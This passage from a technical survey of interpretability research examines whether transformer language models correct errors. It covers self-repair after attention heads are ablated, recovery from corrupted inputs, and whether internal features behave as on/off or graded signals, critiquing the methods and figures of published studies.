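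Continuous feedback also passes errors on to the next step. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that when Gaussian noise was added to the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, Coconut lost more accuracy on maths problems than a method that writes some of its steps as tokens. *SCOPE* (2026) reports a stronger contrast on a task that applies a series of operations to a hidden state. With pure vector feedback, scores were 0.01 to 0.06 beyond two steps, and turning key results into tokens partly solved the problem.

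*Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) gives a counterexample. Its model reasons in vectors before it writes a program. Noise turned these vectors almost at right angles to the originals, with a cosine of 0.116, but the share of programming problems solved fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%. The text of the programs changed much more than their correctness. The model tolerated the noise, but it did not necessarily restore the original vectors, since it may have needed little of the information in them.

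A loop can correct errors without using tokens. The state-dependent recurrent networks that Chung and colleagues tested did so with continuous updates. The weakness of continuous reasoning may therefore come from how models learn to do it rather than from continuity itself.

### Basins and chaos in generated text

Since generation is a loop, a model might get stuck in a basin of false answers. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by sampling 20 answers to each of 61 prompts. For 27 prompts, the samples included at least two correct and two false answers. Akarlar then patched an activation from a false run into a correct one, or the reverse, and let the model continue. At the best layer for each direction, 87.5% of correct runs became false, while 33.3% of false runs became correct.

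Akarlar concludes that false answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. A simpler explanation is that almost any change to a correct run might make the answer worse, since the model was correct only 10.4% of the time when it answered the same prompts again without a patch. Corruption succeeded in at least 54.2% of trials at every layer. The controls covered only the attempts to correct false runs, and Akarlar did not test replacing one correct run with another.

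The numbers are also noisy, because each condition had only 24 trials from eight prompts. The same single patch at layer 20 corrected 29.2% of false runs in one experiment and 12.5% in another. Since a patch replaces a whole activation, the study also does not show that either kind of answer recovers from a small disturbance.

Jaca and colleagues made smaller changes by adding a random vector of fixed length to the embeddings of a prompt. They ran the model without random sampling and compared the resulting chains of thought. The runs separated in sudden jumps but stayed within a bounded region, which the researchers interpret as a sign of chaos. In their analysis, attention and the MLPs enlarged disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connections counteracted the growth.

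Token choice could explain the jumps without chaos inside the layers. Two runs stay similar while they produce the same tokens, and they separate when a disturbance first changes a token. Normalisation keeps activations within a limited range anyway, so bounded runs are weak evidence.

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) measured how the final activation changes from one token to the next during reasoning, and found an average cosine of about −0.4 between consecutive changes. Completely independent activations would give about −0.5, because each activation is the end of one change and the start of the next. The result therefore mostly shows that neighbouring tokens have different activations, although Anderson interprets it as oscillation rather than a smooth flow towards attractors.

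Attractors are hard to look for in ordinary generation because the text grows with every token and so never returns to an earlier state. Repeated paraphrasing avoids this problem because each round replaces the whole text. Jaca and colleagues cite experiments by Wang and colleagues in which a language model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The texts settled into cycles, which Chytas and Singh describe as having a period of two, meaning that the model alternated between two versions.

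## Self-repair after parts are removed or inputs corrupted

Researchers can also disturb a model by removing one of its parts or damaging its input. When they ablate an attention head that supports a prediction, the prediction often changes less than the head's contribution would suggest, because other parts change their contributions too. This is called self-repair. Much of the effect comes from components that were already counteracting the ablated head and have less to counteract once it is gone, so self-repair is not necessarily evidence of error correction.

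### Measuring self-repair

A language model picks its next token using scores called logits. The final residual stream is the sum of all the components' outputs, so if we treat the final normalisation as fixed, each component adds a definite amount to each token's logit. This amount is the component's direct effect, which excludes any influence that passes through later components.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 logits on the correct token. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the token's logit by 2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.6, the rest of the model has made up 1.4 logits, or 70%. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this as

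self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Here it is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4. This is a net figure. Some later components may need the head's output and do worse without it, so if they lose 0.5 logits while others gain 1.9, the measured repair is still 1.4.

The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation removes the full 2.0 logits. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output, and if that average adds 0.5 logits to the token, only 1.5 are lost. The same fall of 0.6 would then mean a repair of 0.9 logits, or 60%. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect near zero but varies between texts. Of the three, zero ablation tends to disturb the length of the residual stream most, which changes the final normalisation. For one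 head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been supporting it.

### Backup heads

Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy this name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, other heads, which they called backup heads, copied the name instead.

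In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads contribute. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name was 2.57 higher than that of the other name. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the combined contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check whether this rise mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 logits that the backup heads had gained, so other components probably made up some of the difference.

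The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to every kind of damage. Gong and colleagues ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each became after the name movers were removed. The ranking had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

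### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person played, and ablated whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with those from 15 other prompts. In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more, which they called the Hydra effect. Many later MLPs had been lowering the logit of the model's preferred token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

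McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate these responses. A first component outputs *x* = *u*, where *u* is the input, and a second component adds *f*, so the output is *y* = *x* + *f*. There are two simple ways to make *y* stay the same when an experimenter sets *x* to zero:

- **Erasure:** *f* = −*x*. The output is *u* − *u* = 0 before the ablation and 0 + 0 = 0 after it.
- **Self-repair:** *f* is 0 as long as *x* = *u*, and *u* otherwise. The output is *u* + 0 = *u* before the ablation and 0 + *u* = *u* after it.

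In both cases the ablation has no effect on the output, but only in the second does another component take over the lost function. Erasure can also be partial. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a later component that always subtracts 70% of what an earlier one adds. If the earlier component adds 2.0 logits, the later one subtracts 1.4, so removing the earlier component lowers the output by only the net 0.6. This is the same 70% repair as in the first example, although nothing has replaced the missing component. The general damping described in the section on cancellation between layers would produce some apparent repair in the same way.

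### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the repair in GPT-2 small by working out what one opposing head does. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 7 in layer 10 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained across ordinary web text.

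In the indirect-object task, the right answer is a name that already appears in the prompt, so copy suppression works against it. Once the name movers are removed, the head has a weaker prediction to suppress, so it subtracts less. This head and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the repair.

McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. The direction that represents the predicted name had little effect on most backup heads, so they seem to respond to some other part of the name movers' output.

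Copy suppression can also repair itself. If an experimenter ablates the head in layer 10, the unwanted token remains strongly predicted, so the head in layer 11 suppresses it more. The same mechanism can therefore preserve either a prediction or the suppression of one, depending on the experiment.

### Repair on ordinary text

These studies used narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on the kind of text models learn from. They ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training data. On average across all the tokens, ablating many of the heads changed the correct token's logit by less than the head's direct effect. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so they then compared several models on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair there too.

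The repair was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. Some tokens showed almost no repair, while on others it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the result of ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

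### Normalisation, attention weights and neurons

Part of the repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Before a model computes its logits, LayerNorm or a similar step divides the residual stream by a factor *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes,

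Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the ablated head contributed 2.0 of it. If *S*/*S*′ is 1.05, the logit changes by 0.75 − 2.10 = −1.35 instead of −2.0, so normalisation has repaired 0.65 logits, or about a third of the loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, *S*/*S*′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

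Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a removed head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough indication. They limited the figure for each token to between 0% and 100% before averaging, because a few extreme values would otherwise have dominated the result.

Normalisation matters less when researchers measure the margin between two tokens. A 5% increase adds 0.75 to a logit of 15 but only about 0.13 to a margin of 2.57. It also widens the margin whether the leading token is right or wrong. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed in the indirect-object task, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so normalisation is not the main cause of that increase.

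The weights inside an attention head can compensate in a similarly passive way. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens. The first two each have an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, while the third has a weight and value of 0, so the head outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If an experimenter removes the first token's attention score, the second token's weight rises to 1 because the weights must still sum to 1, and the output is unchanged. The output falls to 0 only if the experimenter removes both scores. This is ordinary redundancy, because the two tokens carried the same information.

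Neurons in the later MLPs also contribute to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and found that, on most of the tokens they selected, the MLP neuron that repaired most had been lowering the correct token's logit and now lowered it less. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the single most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The most helpful neurons differ between prompts. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and most of these changes cancelled out.

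### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured these sources of repair separately in the indirect-object task. After they removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and MLPs outside the suppressing group, 0.32 from weaker copy suppression, and 0.14 from normalisation.

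Self-repair also varied across six Pythia models trained on the same data, when ablations were chosen to remove 0.5 logits of direct effect from each. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, so its margin ended slightly higher than before. The largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that the largest model had less suppression to remove. In the intact models, the suppressing heads reduced the margin by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

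The largest model still had backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues kept those heads from responding to a somewhat larger ablation, the damage increased by about 0.30 logits. But the total response of all the heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups was only 0.07, perhaps because other heads changed in the opposite direction.

The trend comes from one task, although Gupta and colleagues also found it when they rounded the weights of the name-copying heads to 4 bits instead of removing the heads. Activation plateaus show the opposite trend, since Janiak and colleagues found that their boundaries are sharper in larger models. Self-repair and plateaus are therefore unlikely to reflect the same process.

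### Switches or standing counterweights

In the toy model of self-repair, the second component switches on only when the first one fails. An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, so it cannot show whether real components behave this way. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore changes a signal gradually.

They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to values between those for the true and the false statement, on a scale called the dose, λ. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 puts it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons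 and other directions contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ.

The slope γ measures how the later component responds to the core signal, and *own* is what the component contributes when that signal is absent. For example, if *own* is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component subtracts 1 logit from the correct verdict in the intact model and adds 0.5 when the core signal is absent. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

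The response changed roughly linearly with the dose. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation in the four models. A switch would have stayed at its resting value until the signal became weak enough, and then jumped. The strength of the response also correlated with how closely the core neuron's output direction matched the later component's input weights, which suggests that the connection exists in the intact model and does not depend on the ablation.

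The evidence is limited to directions that Ahmad and colleagues selected for raising or lowering the logits of words for truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ for other directions. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The fits also use averages over many prompts, and these averages could form a straight line even if the component switched abruptly at a different dose on each prompt.

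The linear account can nonetheless cover both kinds of head in the indirect-object task. If removing the name movers counts as a dose of 0, the backup heads have a combined *own* of 1.68 and a slope of −1.11, based on figures from Gong and colleagues. The backup heads support the right name even in the intact model, whereas copy-suppressing heads oppose it, but both become more favourable to the right name as the name movers' signal weakens. Gong and colleagues also found that the backup response grew as they removed one, two and then three name movers. In the same task, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten later heads, and seven fitted the linear rule, all as counterweights.

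Like the damping between neighbouring layers, a linear response has no noise margin. If later components always compensate for 70% of a loss, they reduce a loss of 0.2 logits to 0.06 and a loss of 2.0 to 0.6. Counterweights also subtract a share of whatever signal they receive, right or wrong, so they have no correct value to restore. Most self-repair therefore looks like reduced sensitivity rather than digital error correction. Backup heads come closer because they read the name from the prompt again, recovering information the ablation removed. But their repair is graded, whereas von Neumann's majority gates remove the effect of a single wrong input entirely.

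### Why self-repair arises

A language model never loses an attention head in normal use, so it isn't obvious why training would teach it to compensate for losing one. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

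Dropout might still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But the two families also differ in other ways, including whether they use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one GPT-2 head increased as the model was trained further on the indirect-object task. It suggests dropout and a growing number of backup heads as causes but tests neither. A better test would compare models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

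McGrath and colleagues propose that training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would favor networks that still work without it. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture.

Opposing components may simply be useful in the intact model. Copy suppression corrects a tendency to repeat words, and the head in layer 10 also reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence, which most of the other heads increase. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that small and large models may differ because later suppression corrects an overshoot in the small ones. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final level in the middle layers and then fell. In the two largest, it was strongest at the output, and there was less suppression. The overshoot and the suppression also tended to develop together during training, but this does not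 show that one caused the other.

Backup heads need a different explanation. Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a provisional answer and each layer acts to reduce its remaining error. If a name mover has not copied the name, the stream still contains the signal that a name is needed, and a later head can respond to it. In support of this, the backup heads copy names on other text even when nothing has been ablated, and they began to copy names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, heads with more basic functions, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis probably explains only part of what a model does.

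Of these explanations, only the two versions of dropout require training to reward a model for surviving damage. Self-repair could instead be a by-product of normalisation, components that counteract one another, and several heads that can do the same job.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Damaged text, unlike a missing head, occurs in normal use. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models still give the right answer when part of the input is wrong. They trained two small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences, then replaced some of the numbers. They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. In these tests, they deleted words, replaced them with words like "the" and "of", scrambled their letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences.

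The small models trained only on undamaged sequences, though with dropout. With 10% of the numbers replaced by zeros, the larger of the two was still right 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67% with 30% replaced and to 23% with half replaced. The model can succeed without restoring the missing numbers. Garg and Beck never changed the last number, so in the sequence 100, 97, 0, 91, 88, the model could predict 85 from the 88 and the difference between any two undamaged neighbours.

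Patching activations from a run on the undamaged input into a run on the corrupted input showed where the damage mattered. At the first layer of the larger model, patching a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all the effect came from patching the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The five language models showed the same two phases at different depths.

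The two phases show where the input's influence is at each layer, but not whether the model has removed an error. Garg and Beck interpret them as the path that repair takes through the network. However, attention moves information towards the final position in any successful prediction, and it would carry the effects of wrong numbers along with those of right ones.

In successful cases, the activation at the final position kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with its undamaged counterpart throughout the larger of the small models. In failed cases, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. The successful runs stayed close to the undamaged run from the start, whereas one would expect the similarity to start low and then rise if the layers were restoring a damaged signal.

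Garg and Beck also tested whether particular attention heads were responsible. They changed one layer at a time, making some or all of its eight heads attend equally to every earlier token. With all eight changed, average accuracy was 95% when a tenth of the numbers were corrupted and 65% when three tenths were, almost the same as without the change. So no single layer's heads seem essential on average, but attention as a whole must be, because it is the only way these models can move information between positions. The other nine layers may have compensated, which would be a form of self-repair.

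The logit's response was more curved in failed cases. Garg and Beck moved the undamaged activation towards the corrupted one in steps and compared the change in the logit with a straight-line prediction from the initial slope. The prediction was good for both groups at a quarter of the distance, but at the full distance its error in the last layer was about six to eight times as large for failed cases as for successful ones.

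They argue that this reflects greater curvature and not just a larger displacement, because the ratio between the two groups' errors grew with the step size. But simple curvature would leave that ratio unchanged, since if both errors grow with the square of the step, doubling the step multiplies each by four. A growing ratio suggests a sharper bend, which a larger displacement could reach while a smaller one did not. The result would therefore fit an activation plateau, with successful cases staying inside and failed ones crossing the boundary. Some difference between the groups is also unavoidable, since a failed case is one in which the output changed a lot.

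Further training on sequences with half of their numbers corrupted raised the accuracy of the larger of the small models from 40% to 50% when 90% of the numbers were corrupted. The model lost almost no accuracy on uncorrupted sequences. Its response also became closer to a straight line, which could mean that its flat region widened, since a flat response is also a straight line. Similar training of Llama-3-8B gave less consistent gains.

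In the five language models, a linear classifier could often predict failure before the model produced any output. It used only the activation after the first transformer block, at the end of the corrupted prompt, and had a mean AUC of 0.78. When Garg and Beck flagged the 10% of inputs with the highest predicted risk, they caught 16% to 33% of all failures, depending on the model. Of the flagged inputs, 58% to 77% failed.

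The classifier may partly measure how badly the input is corrupted, because this test mixed lightly and heavily corrupted inputs, and the heavily corrupted ones fail more often. A similar classifier could tell corrupted from uncorrupted science questions with an AUC of at least 0.95 at the same layer. When Garg and Beck made separate predictions for each level of corruption in the small models, similarity to the uncorrupted activation still predicted success with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. However, calculating this similarity requires the uncorrupted input, which is not available in normal use.

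## Whether features are on or off, or graded

A feature is binary for a network if later layers respond to whether it is present but not to how strong it is. A 3 V logic gate works this way, since it responds the same way to inputs of 2.1 V and 3 V, but most self-repair depends on the strength of the signal.

Whether a feature is on-or-off or graded depends on how later layers respond to it, so a histogram of its strengths can't settle the question. Strengths that cluster tightly around 0 and 1 are still graded if a later layer multiplies them by 10 and passes on the difference between 0.95 and 1.05. Strengths spread evenly from 1 to 3 still count as one value if every later layer has a threshold at 0.5 and a flat response above it. Hänni and colleagues assume Boolean features in their theory. Testing whether a trained network has them requires changing the strength of an active feature and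 checking whether anything in later layers changes.

### Binary sparse coders

The most direct way to test whether presence alone describes a model's activations is to throw the strengths away. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, did this with a small change to the SAE. Their starting point multiplies an activation *x* by an encoder matrix, keeps the *k* largest results, sets the rest to zero, and multiplies by a decoder matrix. They added a step that replaces every positive number with 1:

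*x̂* = *W*_dec Binarise[TopK(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)] + *b*_dec

When a step function turns each feature on or off, an active feature adds the same vector every time. The step function's slope is zero almost everywhere, which would block gradient descent, so training used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

Quirke and colleagues used a variant called a skip-transcoder in most of their experiments. It predicts an MLP's output from its input and has an extra linear path between the two. They trained binary and continuous versions on the small language model SmolLM2-135M. To score a feature, they prompted a language model to explain when the feature fires, then used a second prompt to predict from that explanation where it fires. Averaged over features, the binary versions scored at least as well as the continuous ones at every layer and every *k* tested. But patching in the binary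 versions' output raised SmolLM2's prediction error more than patching in the continuous versions' output.

The binary versions also had more features that fire extremely often. At layer 9, the most frequent one fired on over half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. Such features hardly affect a plain average of the scores. Suppose that 99 features score 0.9 and each fire on 0.1% of tokens, while one scores 0.5 and fires on half of them. The plain average is about 0.90, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.57. When the actual scores were weighted this way, the binary versions lost their advantage and the continuous ones scored slightly higher.

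In a continuous coder, many features have a clear meaning only when they are strong. One, for example, fired inside Python documentation at high strengths and in unrelated contexts at low ones. Binarising removes the low strengths, and Quirke and colleagues think the information these held moved to the frequent, uninterpretable features. They suspect that polysemanticity, the response of one feature to several unrelated things, cannot be eliminated, but say they cannot prove it.

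The pattern did not hold in their larger experiment, on SmolLM2-1.7B, where the binary version still led after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one score and 0.70 against 0.67 on another, though this was a single training run. The higher prediction error could mean that later layers use the strengths, or that the binary coder failed to find the right features. The linear path can also carry graded information around the binary features, and so hide some of the effect of removing strengths.

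### Binary autoencoders and codebooks

Frequent features are not an inevitable result of binarising. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, penalise them during training. Their encoder outputs 1 for any value of zero or more and 0 otherwise. For each batch of activations, they add a penalty proportional to

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

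where *p*ᵢ is the share of the batch on which feature *i* is on. A feature that is on half the time contributes 0.5, and one that is on 1% of the time contributes 0.07. A second penalty discourages features from varying together.

In two Llama 3.2 models, this autoencoder had no very frequent features, and at four of the five layers tested it had more active features than any of the alternatives. Its features were less interpretable on average than those of a TopK autoencoder at all five layers, which Cho and colleagues attribute to complex features that are hard to put into words. They saw no significant difference in reconstruction error, which is roughly true of the comparison with TopK, but at layer 14 of the smaller model an ordinary ReLU autoencoder's error was more than a thousand times lower.

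Cho and colleagues also tried grouping the binary outputs into numbers with more levels. With four bits per feature, which allows 16 strengths, the error at layer 11 fell by 40% and the number of active features fell from 5,464 to 2,841. They explain that the one-bit version splits a continuous attribute into several binary features, and the extra bits merge these again. A binary dictionary can therefore describe a graded quantity quite well, just as a computer can store a temperature in bits, so its success is not evidence that the model's own features are binary.

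An older approach put the discrete step into the network itself. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted a codebook, a fixed list of vectors, after attention heads or MLPs in trained transformers. The codebook compares each output with every vector in the list, picks the *k* with the highest cosine similarity, and passes on their sum in place of the original. The researchers then trained the whole network further so that it could adapt.

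This builds restoration into the network, because any disturbance too small to change which *k* vectors are closest disappears completely. The strength of the original output is also discarded. With eight codes per attention head, the loss of a 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text rose from 2.41 to 2.74, about the same as that of an unmodified 160-million-parameter model. With 64 codes, it was 2.55.

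Tamkin and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of an automaton with 100 states and found codes that stood for single states. When they replaced one state's codes with another's in the MLP layers, the predictions shifted almost entirely to the second state, as expected. Later layers in this network respond to discrete values because the components with codebooks output nothing else, though the residual stream can still take many values, since it sums the outputs of many codebooks. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to use discrete codes, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models do.

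How much performance a network loses with a binary code may depend on what it has to output. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) reports that a learned binary sparse code scored within half a point of its real-valued version at every width in one set of tests. On regression, where the network outputs a number, binarising made every type of code perform somewhat worse.

### Strengths above the threshold

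In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured how far active features were above the point at which they switch on, using ordinary SAEs at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B. Each feature in these SAEs has a learned threshold. The SAE outputs 0 for readings below the threshold and leaves readings above it unchanged. The median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds. Karne reasonably concludes that the active features are not borderline noise, but the results could also suggest a gap between "off" and "on".

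A smooth distribution would give almost the same numbers. If readings became exponentially rarer above the threshold, with no gap, and their median were 1.67 times the threshold, about 10% of them would lie within 10% of the threshold. The SAE also sets everything below the threshold to zero, which would hide any readings just under it.

A more basic problem is that the threshold comes from the SAE, not the model. Suppose training adds a penalty λ to the loss for every active feature. Leaving out a feature of strength *a* adds about *a*² to the squared error, so activating the feature lowers the loss only when *a* exceeds √λ. Raising the penalty therefore raises the threshold, even though the model is unchanged.

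Which features an SAE finds also depends on incidental details of its training. In *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), an SAE retrained on activations stored with 16 bits instead of 32 kept 60.6% of its features, although the original SAE gave almost identical readings on both versions. Changing one value in a million by the smallest possible amount was enough to lose about 30% of the features.

An SAE can make one continuous quantity look like two on/off features. Its feature activations are never negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs one feature for each sign. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among the features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The two features in each pair point in almost exactly opposite directions. Some of the frequent features tracked how far a token was from the start of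 its sentence, paragraph or text. When they removed the frequent features' directions and trained a new SAE, it had far fewer frequent features, so the frequent features seem to reflect something real in the residual stream.

### Step functions inside the model

A better way to test how a model uses its features is to remove differences in their strength while the model runs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using transformers they had trained on Python code with nearly all weights fixed at zero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so the researchers could isolate a small circuit for each of 20 tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string.

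They then put a step function at every point in a circuit. It outputs a low value *l* if its input is below (*l* + *r*)/2, and a high value *r* otherwise. Training turned the steps on gradually and adjusted *l* and *r* for each point. The circuits for many tasks still worked, so they can run on two values per feature. The results were noisy, but larger models with the same number of non-zero weights tended to tolerate the steps better. However, every task was a choice between two answers, which probably favours two-valued features.

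Some features were not simply on or off. One took three values, depending on whether a position was outside a list, inside a list, or inside a nested list. Others grew steadily through the text, which allowed attention to favour recent tokens.

The circuit that counts brackets is graded at one stage and nearly binary at the next. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, so the strength of its output represents the nesting depth. A later head compares this strength with a threshold and switches on only inside nested lists. But the average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Among 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would make the model close a nested list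 with too few brackets. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. The threshold makes the final decision clear-cut, but it cannot correct an average that is already on the wrong side.

### Quantities

Other quantities are spread over several graded features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes ten features that together represent the number of characters so far in a line of text. Their ranges overlap, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Later layers could use which of these two are on to place the count in one of three ten-character ranges. They could estimate it more precisely from the features' strengths, which rise and fall smoothly with the count. The ranges also widen as the count grows.

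A model may respond mainly to coarse distinctions even when the input is a quantity. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. They fitted simple linear formulas to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer. The table gives the share of variation that each formula explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths.

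| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| True difference between the lengths | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Differences in number and in unit | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Several thresholds on each difference | 0.84 | 0.75 |

All differences are logarithmic. Discarding the size of the differences improved the prediction, most of all when the lengths were nearly equal. The model therefore behaves as if it had two on/off cues, and it often fails when they conflict. But graded features might fit equally well if the response to them rises and then levels off, a pattern that on/off cues can imitate but a linear formula cannot represent.

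### Days of the week

The best-known circular features represent the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that several models arrange the seven days in a circle, and that two of them use the circle to add days. It also reported that the circle represents time continuously, so a point between Monday and Tuesday would be meaningful.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the days behave more like seven separate states. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved an activation along it at a steady speed. When they did this at layer 2, later activations changed little near each day and quickly in between, like the plateaus between two prompts. At layer 28, close to the output, the changes were smoother. This may explain why *Manifold Steering Reveals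 the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, which also steered at a late layer, found gradual changes in behaviour.

The positions between days on the circle also did not seem to represent the time of day. Mentioning an hour turned the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" turned it about as much as mentioning an hour did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

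The radius, however, varied gradually with uncertainty. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. At an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain. The same plane therefore seems to hold both a discrete value, the day, and a graded one, the confidence. The finding about confidence is only a correlation between prompts and positions, so it does not establish that later layers use the radius.

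Days are already discrete, so the result may not hold for continuous concepts such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work. Part of the pattern came from the output scores of the weekday names, although a weaker version remained without them.

### Rounding activations

A network that relies only on whether features are on or off should tolerate coarse rounding of its activations. Rounding to *b* bits leaves 2^*b* possible values for each number, which is 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. If the network still works after rounding, its noise margin is at least large enough to absorb the rounding errors. This does not show that the network uses only two values, because one that works with 4 bits may need all 16.

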